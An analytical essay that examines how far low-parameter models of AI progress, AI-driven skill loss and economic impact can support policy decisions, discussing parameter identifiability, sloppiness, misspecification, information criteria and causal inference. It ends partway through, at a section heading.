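# How much policy weight small fitted models of AI's impact can bear

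## What these models are and what governments are asked to do with them

A low-parameter dynamical model is a short set of equations, often only one or two, that describes how a quantity changes over time. Epidemiologists use such models for the spread of infections, economists for inflation and growth, and climate scientists for global temperature. Researchers now also use them to model how fast AI systems improve, how AI affects the research that produces it, what skills people lose when they hand work to a machine, and how much all this may add to national income. The results reach governments as advice, which may be only a way of picturing a problem or may be a number, such as a share of working time or a percentage point of growth, that an official could copy straight into a rule or a budget.

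Models of this kind have a few basic parts in common. The *state* is the quantity that changes, such as the number of infected people or the size of an economy. A *rule*, written as an equation, uses the state's present value to give its rate of change. The rule contains *parameters*, constants such as a growth rate, whose values the modeller must find. Usually there is also an *observed series*, a run of past measurements that the modeller compares with the equation's output.

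The simplest case is exponential growth, dx/dt = rx, where x is the state and r is the only parameter. The time x takes to double is ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 / r, regardless of its size, so a quantity that grows at 7 percent a year doubles about every ten years. Before estimating r, the modeler has to assume that growth is proportional to size. This assumption sets the *functional form*, the shape of the equation, and if it is wrong, estimating r more carefully won't correct it.

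The best-known AI example is the *time horizon*, the length of software task that an AI system completes with 50 percent probability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The standard measurements come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the research organisation posts results for new systems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two doubling times for the leading systems based on METR's data, 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days for the period since 2023. Over three years, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 48 at the slower rate and about 328 at the faster rate. Both estimates use the same equation and overlapping data, and differ only in the starting year.

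### Three families of model

Time horizons belong to the family of *curves of capability against time*. The modeller plots some measure of what AI systems can do, draws a line through the points and extends it. The equation does not include chips, money or researchers. The case for extending the line is that the trend has held so far. The points themselves also depend partly on a model. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each system's successes and failures and uses the task length at which the curve gives a 50 percent chance of success. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) fits other models to the same results and proposes different point estimates.

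*Feedback equations* describe causes that run in a loop. In one group of them, AI speeds up AI research, which yields better AI, which speeds up research again. *Efficiency vs Capability* is a recent example. An earlier one is Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, which found that even partial automation of research quickens later progress, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey by the American policy research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Feedback can also erode human skill. In *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), people delegate a larger share of their tasks to AI when it outperforms them, lose skill for want of practice, and so fall further behind it. Loops of this sort can produce tipping points, which a simple exponential curve cannot.

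*Growth formulas for the economy* turn assumptions about AI into percentage points of output. A basic version multiplies the share of work that AI can do by the saving on each task and spreads the result over a number of years. In more elaborate versions, automation increases investment, which funds more automation. GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI mentioned by Sarma and colleagues, combines a forecast of AI capability with a model of the whole economy. These formulas are of interest to finance ministries because a small change in assumed growth compounds into a large change in expected tax revenue.

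The families are not independent. *Efficiency vs Capability* takes its growth rate for time horizons from METR's curve since 2023. That rate is 1.93 a year, which is equivalent to the 131-day doubling time. An error in the curve therefore carries over into the feedback model, and treating the two as separate pieces of evidence counts some of the evidence twice.

### Where the numbers come from

Two models with the same equations can deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on how the modeller obtained the parameters. The skill-loss model of Park and colleagues has parameters of all three sorts.

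Some of its parameters are *fitted*, meaning the modellers searched for the values that bring the equations closest to the data. They used 102 mathematics scores from PISA, the international test of fifteen-year-olds, covering 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model could have failed to match these scores. The data limit the learning rate to between 0.008 and 0.038, with a best value of 0.013.

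Others are *calibrated* from a single outside study. In one trial, students who had used the AI model GPT-4 without restrictions for four sessions scored 17 percent lower on an exam without it. The modellers set the forgetting rate so that the equation returns exactly that loss, which gives −ln(1 − 0.17) / 4, or 0.047 per session. With one observation and one unknown, the equation is certain to match, so the match does not test the model. The modellers acknowledge that such estimates have no degrees of freedom. The rate also reflects whatever was peculiar to the study, such as its students, their subject or its short duration.

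The remaining parameters are *assumed*. The model sets the scope of AI at 0.7, meaning that AI can perform about 70 percent of cognitive tasks in professional work, and the strength of social pressure to adopt it at 0.5, for "moderate" peer effects. Both values are plausible, but the modellers estimated neither from data. They can only vary such values and see how much the result changes, which is called a sensitivity analysis.

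Readers can mistake a model's close fit to data for evidence about parameters that were assumed rather than fitted. The abstract of *The enrichment paradox* reports both a close fit to the PISA scores and a critical threshold of AI capability, about 0.85 of the human level, beyond which human skill collapses. The close fit supports the fitted parameters, but the threshold comes from simulations that rely on the assumed ones and on faster forgetting than the PISA scores imply. Park and colleagues write that the threshold is a hypothesis derived from the model, not an established fact, but that caution is much easier to miss than the figure. *Efficiency vs Capability* handles borrowed values better. It takes from an outside study the estimate that better algorithms account for 46 percent of the growth in time horizons and more computing power for the rest, but uses a range of 31 to 71 percent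 for the algorithms' share throughout its analysis.

### Five grades of policy weight

*Policy weight* is how much a decision depends on a model's output. It varies with how the model is used, so the same equations may carry little weight in one ministry and a great deal in another.

At the lowest grade, a model serves as an *illustration*. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) models how public trust in government AI and the intensity of scandals about it affect each other. The system's ability to recover from a shock depends on how strongly each scandal feeds the next and how long people remember, so a highly trusted system can be fragile and a distrusted one stable. Lai, Liang and Huang chose the parameters for the purpose and ran the basic simulation with five imaginary citizens. They present the results as implications of the model and say that it must be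 calibrated before anyone uses it to predict. An official can learn from this that the level of trust and its resilience are separate things. That lesson requires little more than correct mathematics and a conceivable set-up.

A model supports a *direction of effect* when a decision relies on the sign of a result and ignores its size. In simulations by Park and colleagues, people who do some of their work without AI keep more of their skill in every setting tried. The trial with GPT-4 also supports this, since students whose version gave hints instead of answers showed no loss. A school authority could reasonably favour some unaided practice on this basis without believing any particular number from the simulations.

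*Ranking of options* requires more of a model. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has listed four ways to slow a leading AI laboratory. One is a temporary pause in which all computing power serves customers. Another sets minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, 70 and 25 percent in its example. A third makes the laboratory do its research with models nine months old. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) writes each option as a constraint on the use of computing power, so that they can be compared, and states what a regulator would have to observe to enforce it. A ranking can still be correct when the model has a good deal of error, because a mistake that inflates the risk under every option equally doesn't change their order. It becomes unreliable when the order depends on a poorly known parameter. For example, whether a plain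 pause is better than moving computing power to safety research depends on how much that research improves safety, which the paper treats as uncertain.

A model supplies a *trigger for action* when a government commits to act, or at least to reconsider, once some quantity crosses a threshold. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their assumptions about slow AI progress when AI systems can complete multiweek software projects unaided, or when AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. They recommend these as prompts for reassessment and warn against automatic trip wires. A trigger needs both a sound threshold and a way to measure when it has been crossed. A multiweek project means at least 80 hours of work, but in May 2026 METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An agency that used METR's time-horizon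 curve to tell when AI could complete such projects would be relying on a part of the curve that METR could not yet measure reliably.

The highest grade is an *exact quantity* that goes into policy unchanged. Park and colleagues propose that 20 percent of tasks, one working day in five, should be free of AI, and report that this preserves 92 percent more capability than their baseline (0.305 against 0.159 on the model's scale from 0 to 1). Capability is 0.218 at 10 percent and 0.418 at 30 percent, so the results give no particular reason to choose 20. A legal duty on employers to meet that figure would be based on an assumed scope, an assumed social pressure and an AI capability fixed at 0.9.

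Higher grades need more evidence because they leave less room for error. Both doubling times for the time horizon imply that it is rising, so either is enough for a decision that depends only on direction. But if a trigger lies five doublings away, a thirty-twofold increase, it would be reached in 980 days at the slower rate and 655 at the faster one, a difference of almost eleven months. The statistical uncertainty in the faster rate alone gives a range of 535 to 805 days. An exact figure for a given date, of the kind a budget requires, depends on r, the starting point and the assumption of exponential growth.

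Drug regulators have already made a similar idea official. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), in effect since July, asks companies to rate "model influence", the weight a model's results will carry beside other evidence, as low, medium or high. The rating should generally be high when the model is the only support for a decision. Companies combine this rating with the harm a wrong decision could do to judge the risk, and a model must pass more testing when the risk is higher. The harm from a wrong decision also matters for AI, so a trigger that only convenes a committee can rest on weaker evidence than one that halts a laboratory.

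### The case for small models and the case against

The argument for using these models is that they let others check the beliefs officials act on. Someone who must decide whether to build testing capacity this year or in five years already holds a belief about the pace of AI, but nobody can check it unless it is written down. A model with three parameters fits on a page and takes almost no computing to run, and a critic can point to the constant she disputes. Sarma and colleagues credit the forecasting models built on trends in computing power with making assumptions open to this kind of criticism. They find that one of these, Davidson's, showed that disagreements about how suddenly AI will advance are largely disagreements about how fast it will automate work.

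Critics answer that people give a number more authority when it is quoted without its assumptions. "A threshold of 0.85", for example, sounds like a measurement. A model with few parameters can also include only a few causes. Park and colleagues grant that curricula, demography and a pandemic affect school results, but technology is the only driver in their equation. Adding the missing causes would not easily fix this, because each needs its own parameter and a short data series cannot determine many parameters at once.

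### A young field

The advantages of a small model depend on whether anyone checks it. In an April 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues examine forecasts of artificial general intelligence, by which they mainly mean AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They contrast the field with weather forecasting and macroeconomics, where competing groups and national agencies have refined their models for decades. Forecasting from computing power has few independent models and few modellers. A single team or person typically produced each influential model, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or try other assumptions.

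Outputs also depend heavily on the inputs. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *Biological Anchors* model predicts when such AI will arrive by projecting when computing power will match estimates of what the human brain does. Those estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to them move the predicted date by decades. The model's median was about 2050; later analyses that put newer trend data into models of this type gave central dates around 2030. There is no track record to decide between them, since the event has not happened. The review therefore rates the general shift towards earlier dates as a robust signal, and specific dates and projections of economic impact as weak ones. In the terms used above, this supports a direction and little more. The review advises planners to prepare for a range of scenarios rather than optimise around a single estimate.

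This verdict has limits. The review is not systematic, and large language models drafted most of its text, which the human authors then checked and revised. It focuses on when general AI will arrive, so it does not cover models of skill loss or public trust, although those by Park and colleagues and by Lai and colleagues also each come from one small team. Outside scrutiny has begun in at least one case. METR publishes its data and analysis code, and in October 2026 *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* used the data to reproduce the time-horizon plot and test other ways of drawing it.

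## How a fit is judged: identifiability, sloppiness and model selection

Outside checks like the one *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* ran on METR's data begin with the fit, which can go wrong in two ways. The data may be too limited to determine the parameters, so that very different values would fit just as well. Or the equation may have the wrong shape, in which case the parameters can look precise and still be wrong. Biologists have studied both problems closely because they often have to estimate dozens of unknown rates from a few dozen measurements, and most of the worked cases come from biology.

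The usual measure of how closely an equation fits the measurements is the sum of squared residuals, χ²(p) = Σ [(yᵢ − g(tᵢ, p)) / σᵢ]². Here yᵢ is the measurement at time tᵢ, g(tᵢ, p) is the model's output at that time for a set of parameters p, and σᵢ is the typical size of the measurement error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the parameter values that minimise χ² also maximise the *likelihood*, the probability of the data under the model. A small χ² shows that one set of values fits well, but not how many others fit equally well.

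### Whether the data fix the parameters

A parameter is *structurally identifiable* if perfect, noise-free data would determine its value. Formally, any two parameter sets p and p′ that produce the same output, y(p) = y(p′), must have the same value of that parameter, pᵢ = pᵢ′ (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021, *On structural and practical identifiability*). The parameters of a weight on a spring that friction slowly brings to rest fail this test. The equation of motion is m x″ + c x′ + k x = 0, where m is the mass, c the friction and k the stiffness of the spring. Doubling all three leaves the motion unchanged, so even a perfectly sharp film of the weight gives only the ratios c/m and k/m. *Delineating Parameter Unidentifiabilities in Complex Models* (2016) uses this as its example of a structurally unidentifiable model.

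Growth models can have the same defect. Suppose a population has a birth rate b, which falls as numbers approach a limit K, and a separate death rate d, so that dx/dt = bx(1 − x/K) − dx. Multiplying out gives (b − d)x − (b/K)x², which has only two coefficients to determine three parameters. The values b = 0.5, d = 0.2, K = 100 and the values b = 0.4, d = 0.1, K = 80 therefore produce identical curves. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) likewise finds that no parameter of a three-parameter logistic model can be recovered on its own. A model of human skill with separate rates for learning and forgetting can have this problem when researchers see only the net change.

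*Practical identifiability* depends on the data that exist. Wieland and colleagues call a model practically identifiable when every estimated parameter has a confidence interval of finite width. That is a low bar for policy, since an interval from 2 to 2,000 is finite. A better test is whether the interval is narrow enough to be useful.

They recommend checking both properties with the *profile likelihood*. The modeller fixes one parameter, refits all the others, and records the lowest χ², then moves the fixed parameter a little and repeats the process. The profile likelihood PL(pᵢ) is the minimum of χ²(p) over all the parameters except pᵢ. The 95 percent confidence interval consists of every value of pᵢ for which PL is within 3.84 of the overall minimum. Refitting the other parameters at each step is essential because they can often compensate for a change in the fixed one.

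If the profile rises past the threshold on both sides, the data bound the parameter from above and below. If it is perfectly flat, the parameter is structurally unidentifiable. Often the profile rises on one side and levels off on the other, so the data give, say, a lower bound but no upper one. More measurements of the same sort can eventually supply the missing bound. A common shortcut measures only how sharply the fit worsens right next to the best value and assumes that the same curvature continues. Wieland and colleagues show a case from synthetic biology in which this shortcut gives a finite interval for a parameter that the data do not bound on one side.

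### The early part of an S-curve

The logistic curve, y = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀))), is the standard description of growth that slows as it nears a ceiling. K is the ceiling, r the early growth rate and t₀ the midpoint, when y reaches half of K and grows fastest. All three are identifiable with perfect data, but in practice how well they can be estimated depends heavily on when the data stop.

Long before the midpoint, exp(−r(t − t₀)) is much larger than 1, so the equation reduces to exponential growth, y ≈ K exp(−r t₀) × exp(rt). The data can determine r and the starting level, K exp(−r t₀), but any higher ceiling K fits as well if the midpoint t₀ is later. With r = 0.5, a tenfold higher ceiling needs a midpoint ln 10 / 0.5, or about 4.6, time units later.

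| Time | K = 100, t₀ = 10 | K = 1000, t₀ = 14.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 4.74 | 4.97 |
| 8 | 26.9 | 35.6 |
| 10 | 50.0 | 91.1 |
| 15 | 92.4 | 550 |
| 20 | 99.3 | 937 |
| 30 | 100 | 1000 |

Up to time 4 the curves differ by less than 5 percent, which ordinary measurement error would hide, but they end tenfold apart. A profile likelihood for the ceiling K on these early data would rule out ceilings close to the values already observed and then level off as K increases, because pure exponential growth, which has an infinite ceiling, also fits.

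In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook (2025) tried to recover the ceiling of a logistic curve from 16 simulated points with random noise added. The true ceiling was 1 and the midpoint was at time 0. The fitting software found no solution when the points lay between −5 and −2, or when they ran up to the midpoint. With points up to time 2, the fitted ceilings ranged from 0.83 to 1.70 over repeated runs, and with points up to time 3 they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18. The noise was severe between −5 and −2, where the true values lie between 0.01 and 0.12 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05. Even with 10,000 early points, a reader of Cook's post who reran the exercise recovered the growth rate to within about 10 percent, but the ceiling and midpoint remained poorly determined.

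*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) reports the same pattern across fields that use such curves, from epidemics to the spread of technologies. Logistic curves often fit past data very well but forecast poorly unless the data run from before the midpoint to after it. By then, much of what a government wanted to forecast has already happened. Forecasters also can't safely assume that a ceiling is close. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes years of forecasts that solar installation was about to level off, while it kept growing at the same rate. Several rival curves also fit the measurements of AI time horizons, so those measurements don't settle whether a ceiling is close.

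### Stiff and sloppy combinations

In the logistic case two combinations of parameters are well determined and one is not. Models with more parameters often have combinations ranging from well to poorly determined, and the standard tool for describing this range is the *Fisher information matrix*. For a least-squares fit whose errors have equal variance σ², the matrix is F = JᵀJ / σ², where J lists how much each predicted value changes when each parameter changes slightly. The eigenvectors of F are particular combinations of parameters, and the matching eigenvalue λ measures how fast the fit worsens as the parameters change along that combination. The uncertainty along it is roughly 1/√λ.

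*Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) introduces sloppiness with a sum of decaying exponentials, such as the total radiation from several radioactive substances with unknown decay rates. Two exponentials are enough to show the effect. Suppose y = exp(−at) + exp(−bt), with true rates a = 1.0 and b = 1.2, and we measure y at times 1, 2 and 3 with an error of σ = 0.01. Without the factor 1/σ², the matrix has diagonal entries 0.231 and 0.130 and off-diagonal entries 0.172, and its eigenvalues are about 0.36 and 0.0013. The larger eigenvalue corresponds to both rates rising together, and the measurements determine this combination to within about 0.017. The smaller corresponds to one rate rising while the other falls, and the uncertainty in this combination is about 0.28, more than the difference of 0.2 between the two rates.

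A direct calculation confirms this. Lowering a by 0.1 and raising b by 0.15 changes none of the three totals by more than 0.008. Raising a by 0.1 and b by 0.15 changes the first total by 0.077, about ten times as much. Transtrum and colleagues call tightly determined combinations *stiff* and loosely determined ones *sloppy*.

Sloppiness is very common. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) examined seventeen published models of processes inside cells, with between about ten and more than 200 parameters, and found that all were sloppy. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the loosest combination of parameters could vary over a thousand times as far as the tightest. The eigenvalues were spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no natural cut-off between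 parameters that matter and those that do not, and most combinations mixed many parameters. The researchers calculated that even if each model were exactly right and had 100 data points per parameter, each accurate to 10 percent, many parameters in most of the models would still be uncertain by more than 100 percent.

One of the seventeen models shows that a model can still be useful when its individual parameters are poorly constrained. It describes how cells respond to growth signals, and an earlier team had fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments. The interval for every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50. The model still gave tight predictions of what would happen when experimenters blocked part of the signalling, and experiments confirmed some of them. The predictions were tight because they depended on the few stiff combinations of parameters that the data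 had fixed.

Measuring each parameter separately would have worked less well. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated that one such prediction involved 24 of the parameters, and that each would have to be known to within 25 percent to match the precision of the joint fit. If 23 were known that well and one only to within a factor of 1,000, the prediction became nearly useless, even though every parameter was now better known than in the joint fit. Models that take one value from a trial and another from a survey and assume a third run the same risk, because nothing makes the errors cancel, even if each value is reasonable by itself.

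According to Transtrum and colleagues, a sloppy model works like a method of interpolation, so its loose parameters are harmless when its predictions fall among the observed data. The two logistic curves predict 7.6 and 8.2 at time 5, one step beyond the data. But at time 20 they predict 99 and 937, because the later forecast depends on the ceiling, which the early data constrain only loosely.

### Sloppy is not the same as unidentifiable

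Researchers often use "sloppy" and "unidentifiable" interchangeably. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) argue in *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* that the two are distinct, and that a model can be either, both or neither. Sloppiness depends on the size of the eigenvalues relative to one another, and *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) puts the rough threshold at a smallest eigenvalue below a thousandth of the largest. Identifiability depends on the size of each eigenvalue relative to the noise. The sum of two exponentials, with a ratio of about 1 to 280, falls somewhat short of the threshold for sloppiness but still illustrates the difference. If the measurement error were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, both rates would be known to within 0.003, but the ratio of the eigenvalues would not change. The early logistic is closer to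 the reverse case, a model that is unidentifiable but not sloppy. Two combinations of its parameters are well determined and one is almost undetermined, with a wide gap between their eigenvalues where a sloppy model would have a gradual spread.

Estimating a model's parameters more precisely can make its predictions worse. Other researchers had selected, from more than 160,000 candidates, five experiments that should together determine all 48 parameters of the growth-signal model to within 10 percent. White and colleagues tested this in simulation, using a more detailed 70-parameter model in place of reality. The parameters became precise, but the model predicted less well than before. The chosen experiments were sensitive to details that the simpler equations left out, and the tightly constrained parameters could no longer compensate. White and colleagues found the same loss of predictive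 accuracy in models of DNA repair.

So a model can forecast well partly because of parameters that do not, strictly, correspond to any real quantity. It can still be used for forecasts within its range, but this is a reason not to treat any one of its fitted constants as a measured fact.

### A narrow interval around the wrong number

Models with few parameters usually avoid sloppiness, and their advocates consider this a strength. With only one or two constants to estimate, even a modest data series gives narrow intervals. But those intervals are valid only if the functional form is right, and fitting so few parameters gives little sign when it is wrong.

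Browning, Flegg and Murphy (2025) demonstrate this in *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability*, using simulated data on cells growing in a dish. They generated the data from dx/dt = r x (1 − (x/K)²) and fitted the ordinary logistic equation, which has x/K in place of (x/K)². The fits were excellent and the growth rate r was practically identifiable every time. But the estimate of r depended on how many cells the experiment started with, even though its true value was always the same.

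In a second simulation, more data made the intervals around the estimates much narrower but barely moved the estimates themselves. Cells spread into a scratch across a dish, and the modeller sees only their average density. The true growth rate was 1 per day in both of two experiments, which differed only in the width of the scratch. With five observations at each time point, the logistic model's estimates were 0.67 in one experiment and 0.89 in the other. With 200, they were 0.693 (95 percent interval 0.689 to 0.697) and 0.913 (0.909 to 0.918). A laboratory would have confidently concluded that two identical cell populations grew at different rates.

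Browning and colleagues then replaced the fixed crowding term with a flexible curve whose shape was estimated from the data. This model gave wider intervals, 0.91 to 1.05 and 0.95 to 1.11, and both contained the true value. They argue that choosing a functional form is as strong an assumption as fixing a parameter at a particular number, and that modellers should try to state their uncertainty accurately before they try to reduce it. But when the data covered only crowded dishes, the flexible model's estimate for sparse ones ranged over several orders of magnitude, while the logistic model gave a precise estimate that came almost entirely from its assumed shape.

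The defence of the simple form is that modellers can find its faults by testing it against new data or looking for patterns in the residuals. A wrong model tends to leave long runs of residuals above and then below the curve, whereas a correct model's residuals scatter at random around it. Browning and colleagues warn, though, that in their cell example a single experiment would probably not have exposed the error. Policy modellers rarely have a second experiment, since there is one world economy and one history of AI progress.

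### Points that repeat one another

Runs in the residuals also make the reported uncertainty too small, because the usual formulas assume that errors are independent. Lambert, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Autocorrelated measurement processes and inference for ordinary differential equation models*, calculated the effect when each error carries over a fraction ρ of the one before, εₜ = ρεₜ₋₁ + νₜ, where νₜ is new random noise. For a model that estimates a constant average, the true variance of the estimate is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times the variance calculated under independence. With ρ = 0.8 the factor is 9, so the correct interval is three times as wide as the reported one, and 30 points carry about as much information as three or four independent ones. They found the formula a reasonable approximation for some models of change over time as well. They name two sources of this correlation, a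 sluggish measuring process and an equation of the wrong form.

Running totals are an extreme case, since each total contains all the earlier ones. *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* (King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues, 2015) simulated 500 outbreaks at each of three noise levels and fitted a simple epidemic model to them. The estimates of how many people each patient infects were about right on average, whether the model was fitted to weekly counts or to running totals. But with running totals, intervals that should have contained the true value 99 percent of the time contained it only about 25 percent of the time. Modellers made the mistake of fitting to running totals during the West African Ebola epidemic. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* compared 16 published estimates and found that the median interval was about 85 percent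 narrower for models that used them.

### Choosing between models

An information criterion scores each equation fitted to the same series, and the lowest score is best. The best known is Hirotugu Akaike's, AIC = 2k − 2 ln L, where L is the model's maximum likelihood and k is the number of fitted parameters. Gideon Schwarz's alternative is BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L, where n is the number of data points. If the errors are normal with constant but unknown variance, −2 ln L equals n ln(RSS/n) plus a constant, where RSS is the sum of squared residuals, and the error variance counts as one of the k parameters.

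AIC estimates how well each fitted model would predict a fresh data set from the same source. Fitting adjusts a model to the noise in its own data, which on average makes it look about 2 units better per parameter on the AIC scale than it will be on new data, so AIC adds a penalty of 2k for k parameters. The derivation assumes many more data points than parameters, independent errors (or a likelihood that accounts for their dependence) and candidates reasonably close to the truth. BIC is used to judge which candidate is most probable given the data, if all were equally probable beforehand. It assumes many data points and a likelihood with one well-defined peak, and it reliably picks the true model only if that model is among the candidates. Its penalty per parameter exceeds AIC's once there are eight or more data points, so it tends to favour smaller models.

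These comparisons are less reliable on short series. With 15 yearly observations, a logistic curve (k = 4, counting the error size) must cut the sum of squared residuals by about 12 percent to beat an exponential (k = 3) on AIC, and by about 17 percent to beat it on BIC. A standard small-sample correction to AIC, which adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1), raises the AIC requirement to about 22 percent. The choice of model can therefore depend on which score the analyst prefers. Autocorrelation is a bigger problem. With ρ = 0.8, a seemingly decisive advantage of 9 units on the −2 ln L scale is equivalent to only about 1, too little to overcome the AIC or BIC penalty.

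Information criteria are also less reliable when the data cover only the early part of an S-curve. The logistic's likelihood has no peak there, because all sufficiently high ceilings fit equally well, so BIC's main assumption fails. Both scores will tend to favour the exponential simply because it has one parameter fewer. That result means only that the data do not yet require a ceiling, and it is not evidence that there is none. The criteria also only rank the candidates against one another, so one comes first even if all of them have the wrong shape.

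*Cross-validation* measures prediction error directly instead of using the formulas. The analyst leaves out part of the data, fits the model to the rest, measures the error on the omitted part, and repeats this until every part has been left out once. The method needs no count of parameters and no particular distribution of errors, but it assumes that the omitted points are independent of the others and resemble the cases the model will face. Neither assumption holds in a time series. If an analyst leaves out 2019 and keeps 2018 and 2020, the model only has to fill a gap between neighbouring years, while policymakers usually need it to forecast beyond the last year of data.

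The remedy is to fit the model to the data up to some year, forecast later years, then move the cut-off forward and repeat. This is a true out-of-sample test, but a short series allows very few of them. With 15 yearly points, at least 8 for fitting and a forecast five years ahead, there are three tests, and they overlap so much that they provide little more evidence than one would. Success over a short horizon is also weak evidence of accuracy over a long one. For example, both logistic curves in the table would pass a test at time 5.

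### Predicting what happens and predicting what a policy does

Every method so far judges a model by how well it reproduces or forecasts observations, but a government that intends to act needs to know what its action would change. For example, a reliable association is enough to forecast the blood pressure of patients who happen to take a drug, whereas a doctor deciding whether to prescribe it needs to know what a patient's blood pressure would be if she did. The causal literature writes the first quantity as P(Y | X = x) and the second as P(Y | do(X = x)). The association between X and Y can even have the opposite sign from the causal effect.

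van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska (2026), in *When Everyone Can Build a Model*, built a simulation in which they do. A drug lowers blood pressure. The simulated records also contain three other variables: one that affects pressure only through the dose, one (B) that influences the dose and shares a hidden cause with pressure, and one (C) that is a common effect of hidden causes of dose and of pressure. The researchers fitted regressions on different sets of these variables and inserted the results into a simple mechanical model of the circulation.

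The model using dose and B recovered the true effect. Dose alone gave the wrong sign, because B and its hidden cause made higher doses go with higher pressure. Dose with all three extra variables fit most closely but also gave the wrong sign. This happened because C is a common effect, and adjusting for a common effect creates an association between its causes even when they are unrelated. In a hospital that admits people with either of two unrelated illnesses, for example, patients without the first must have the second, so the illnesses look linked. When the researchers raised the dose in the simulation, pressure fell, but the model with the best-fitting inputs predicted a rise.

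AIC, BIC and cross-validation would all have selected the wrong inputs here, because C does help to predict pressure among patients whose doses were set in the usual way. More records of the same kind would only have strengthened the evidence for those inputs. The economist Robert Lucas argued similarly that relations estimated under one policy can shift when the policy changes.

Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating is not always understanding*, accept that sloppiness helps prediction, because forecasts need only the few stiff parameter combinations. But for the same reason, a good fit is little evidence that the mechanisms behind the other parameters are real, so a model may be "trustworthy as a forecasting tool and uninformative as a causal explanation".

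The growth-signal model still predicted several interventions correctly, but it had advantages that most policy models lack. Its equations followed the known chemistry step by step, and its data included experiments in which researchers had disabled parts of the system. When modellers can't run experiments, van Aalst and colleagues advise them to list which variables could affect which, check whether the data can determine the effect under each arrangement, and report the range of answers from all the models that fit equally well. In their view, the data don't determine a policy's effect if well-fitting models disagree about it, but models that agree may share a mistake.

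A curve of AI capability against calendar time does not reach even this stage. It may forecast well while investment, chips and research continue as before, but its equation includes none of them, so nobody could use it to calculate what a cap on computing power would do.

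## A two-equation model of human skill loss fitted to school test scores

Unlike a curve of AI capability against time, Park and colleagues' skill-loss model includes a quantity that a government could try to change, the share of work people hand over to AI. Its two headline numbers are a critical AI capability of about 0.85 and a 92 percent gain in retained skill from doing a fifth of tasks without AI. Both numbers depend on both of the model's equations, but the PISA scores bear on only one of them.

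### The equations and their resting points

The model follows human capability H, from 0 for no skill to 1 for full competence, and delegation D, the share of tasks people give to AI:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, people learn at rate α, but only on the tasks they still do themselves, represented by the factor 1 − D. Those with more skill learn faster until they approach mastery, and the constant ε = 0.01 lets someone with no skill begin to learn. People also forget at rate β, in proportion to how much they delegate. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability K exceeds their own skill H, with sensitivity γ, and when others around them delegate, with strength δ.

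Full skill with no delegation (H = 1, D = 0) is a fixed point, a state in which neither quantity changes. For any K below 1, the system returns to this point after a small disturbance, because an expert who outperforms the AI has no reason to use it. At K = 1, it no longer returns. Complete dependence (H = 0, D = 1) is a stable fixed point for every K. For K below 1, there is also a saddle, an unstable fixed point between these two. A boundary line runs through the saddle, and populations that start on one side of the line drift to full skill, while those on the other side drift to dependence.

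With the baseline rates in the supplement (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5) and K = 0.9, the saddle lies at about H = 0.96 and D = 0.06. In the model, only people who are already close to full skill and delegate very little will stay skilled.

### What the test scores can test

Park and colleagues fitted only the first equation to the PISA scores. In place of D they used the share of each country's population with internet access, which ranged from 2 percent in Indonesia in 2003 to 97 percent in Sweden. The AI capability K does not appear in that equation, and neither do γ and δ, so even perfectly accurate PISA scores could not be used to estimate the K at which people tip into dependence.

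The first fit used the average score for the OECD, the group of mostly rich countries that runs PISA, which fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022 over seven data points. The equation followed the scores well, with an R² (the share of the variation that the model reproduces) of 0.92. But the profile likelihood for the learning rate α, which is the best fit attainable at each fixed value of α, was flat from 0.0001 to 0.1. Learning rates across this thousandfold range fitted equally well because forgetting alone can explain the decline, and so can faster forgetting partly offset by faster learning.

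Extending the fit to 15 countries gave the profile a peak, and therefore an interval of 0.008 to 0.038 for α. The larger fit compares countries with little internet, whose scores help estimate the learning term, with countries where nearly everyone is online. This comparison works only if all 15 countries share the same α and β, so that internet access is the only reason their scores changed differently. The interval is narrower partly because of that assumption.

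The three-parameter model's R² of 0.946 for the panel is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the variation is between countries and the model is not needed to explain that. The published BIC values imply a typical error of about 12 PISA points for the equation and a standard deviation of about 52 for the scores as a whole. The OECD average fell by 28 points over the period. Predicting that every country would always repeat its first score would still give an R² of about 0.92 if the typical error were 15 points.

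### Fifteen parameters that nobody counted

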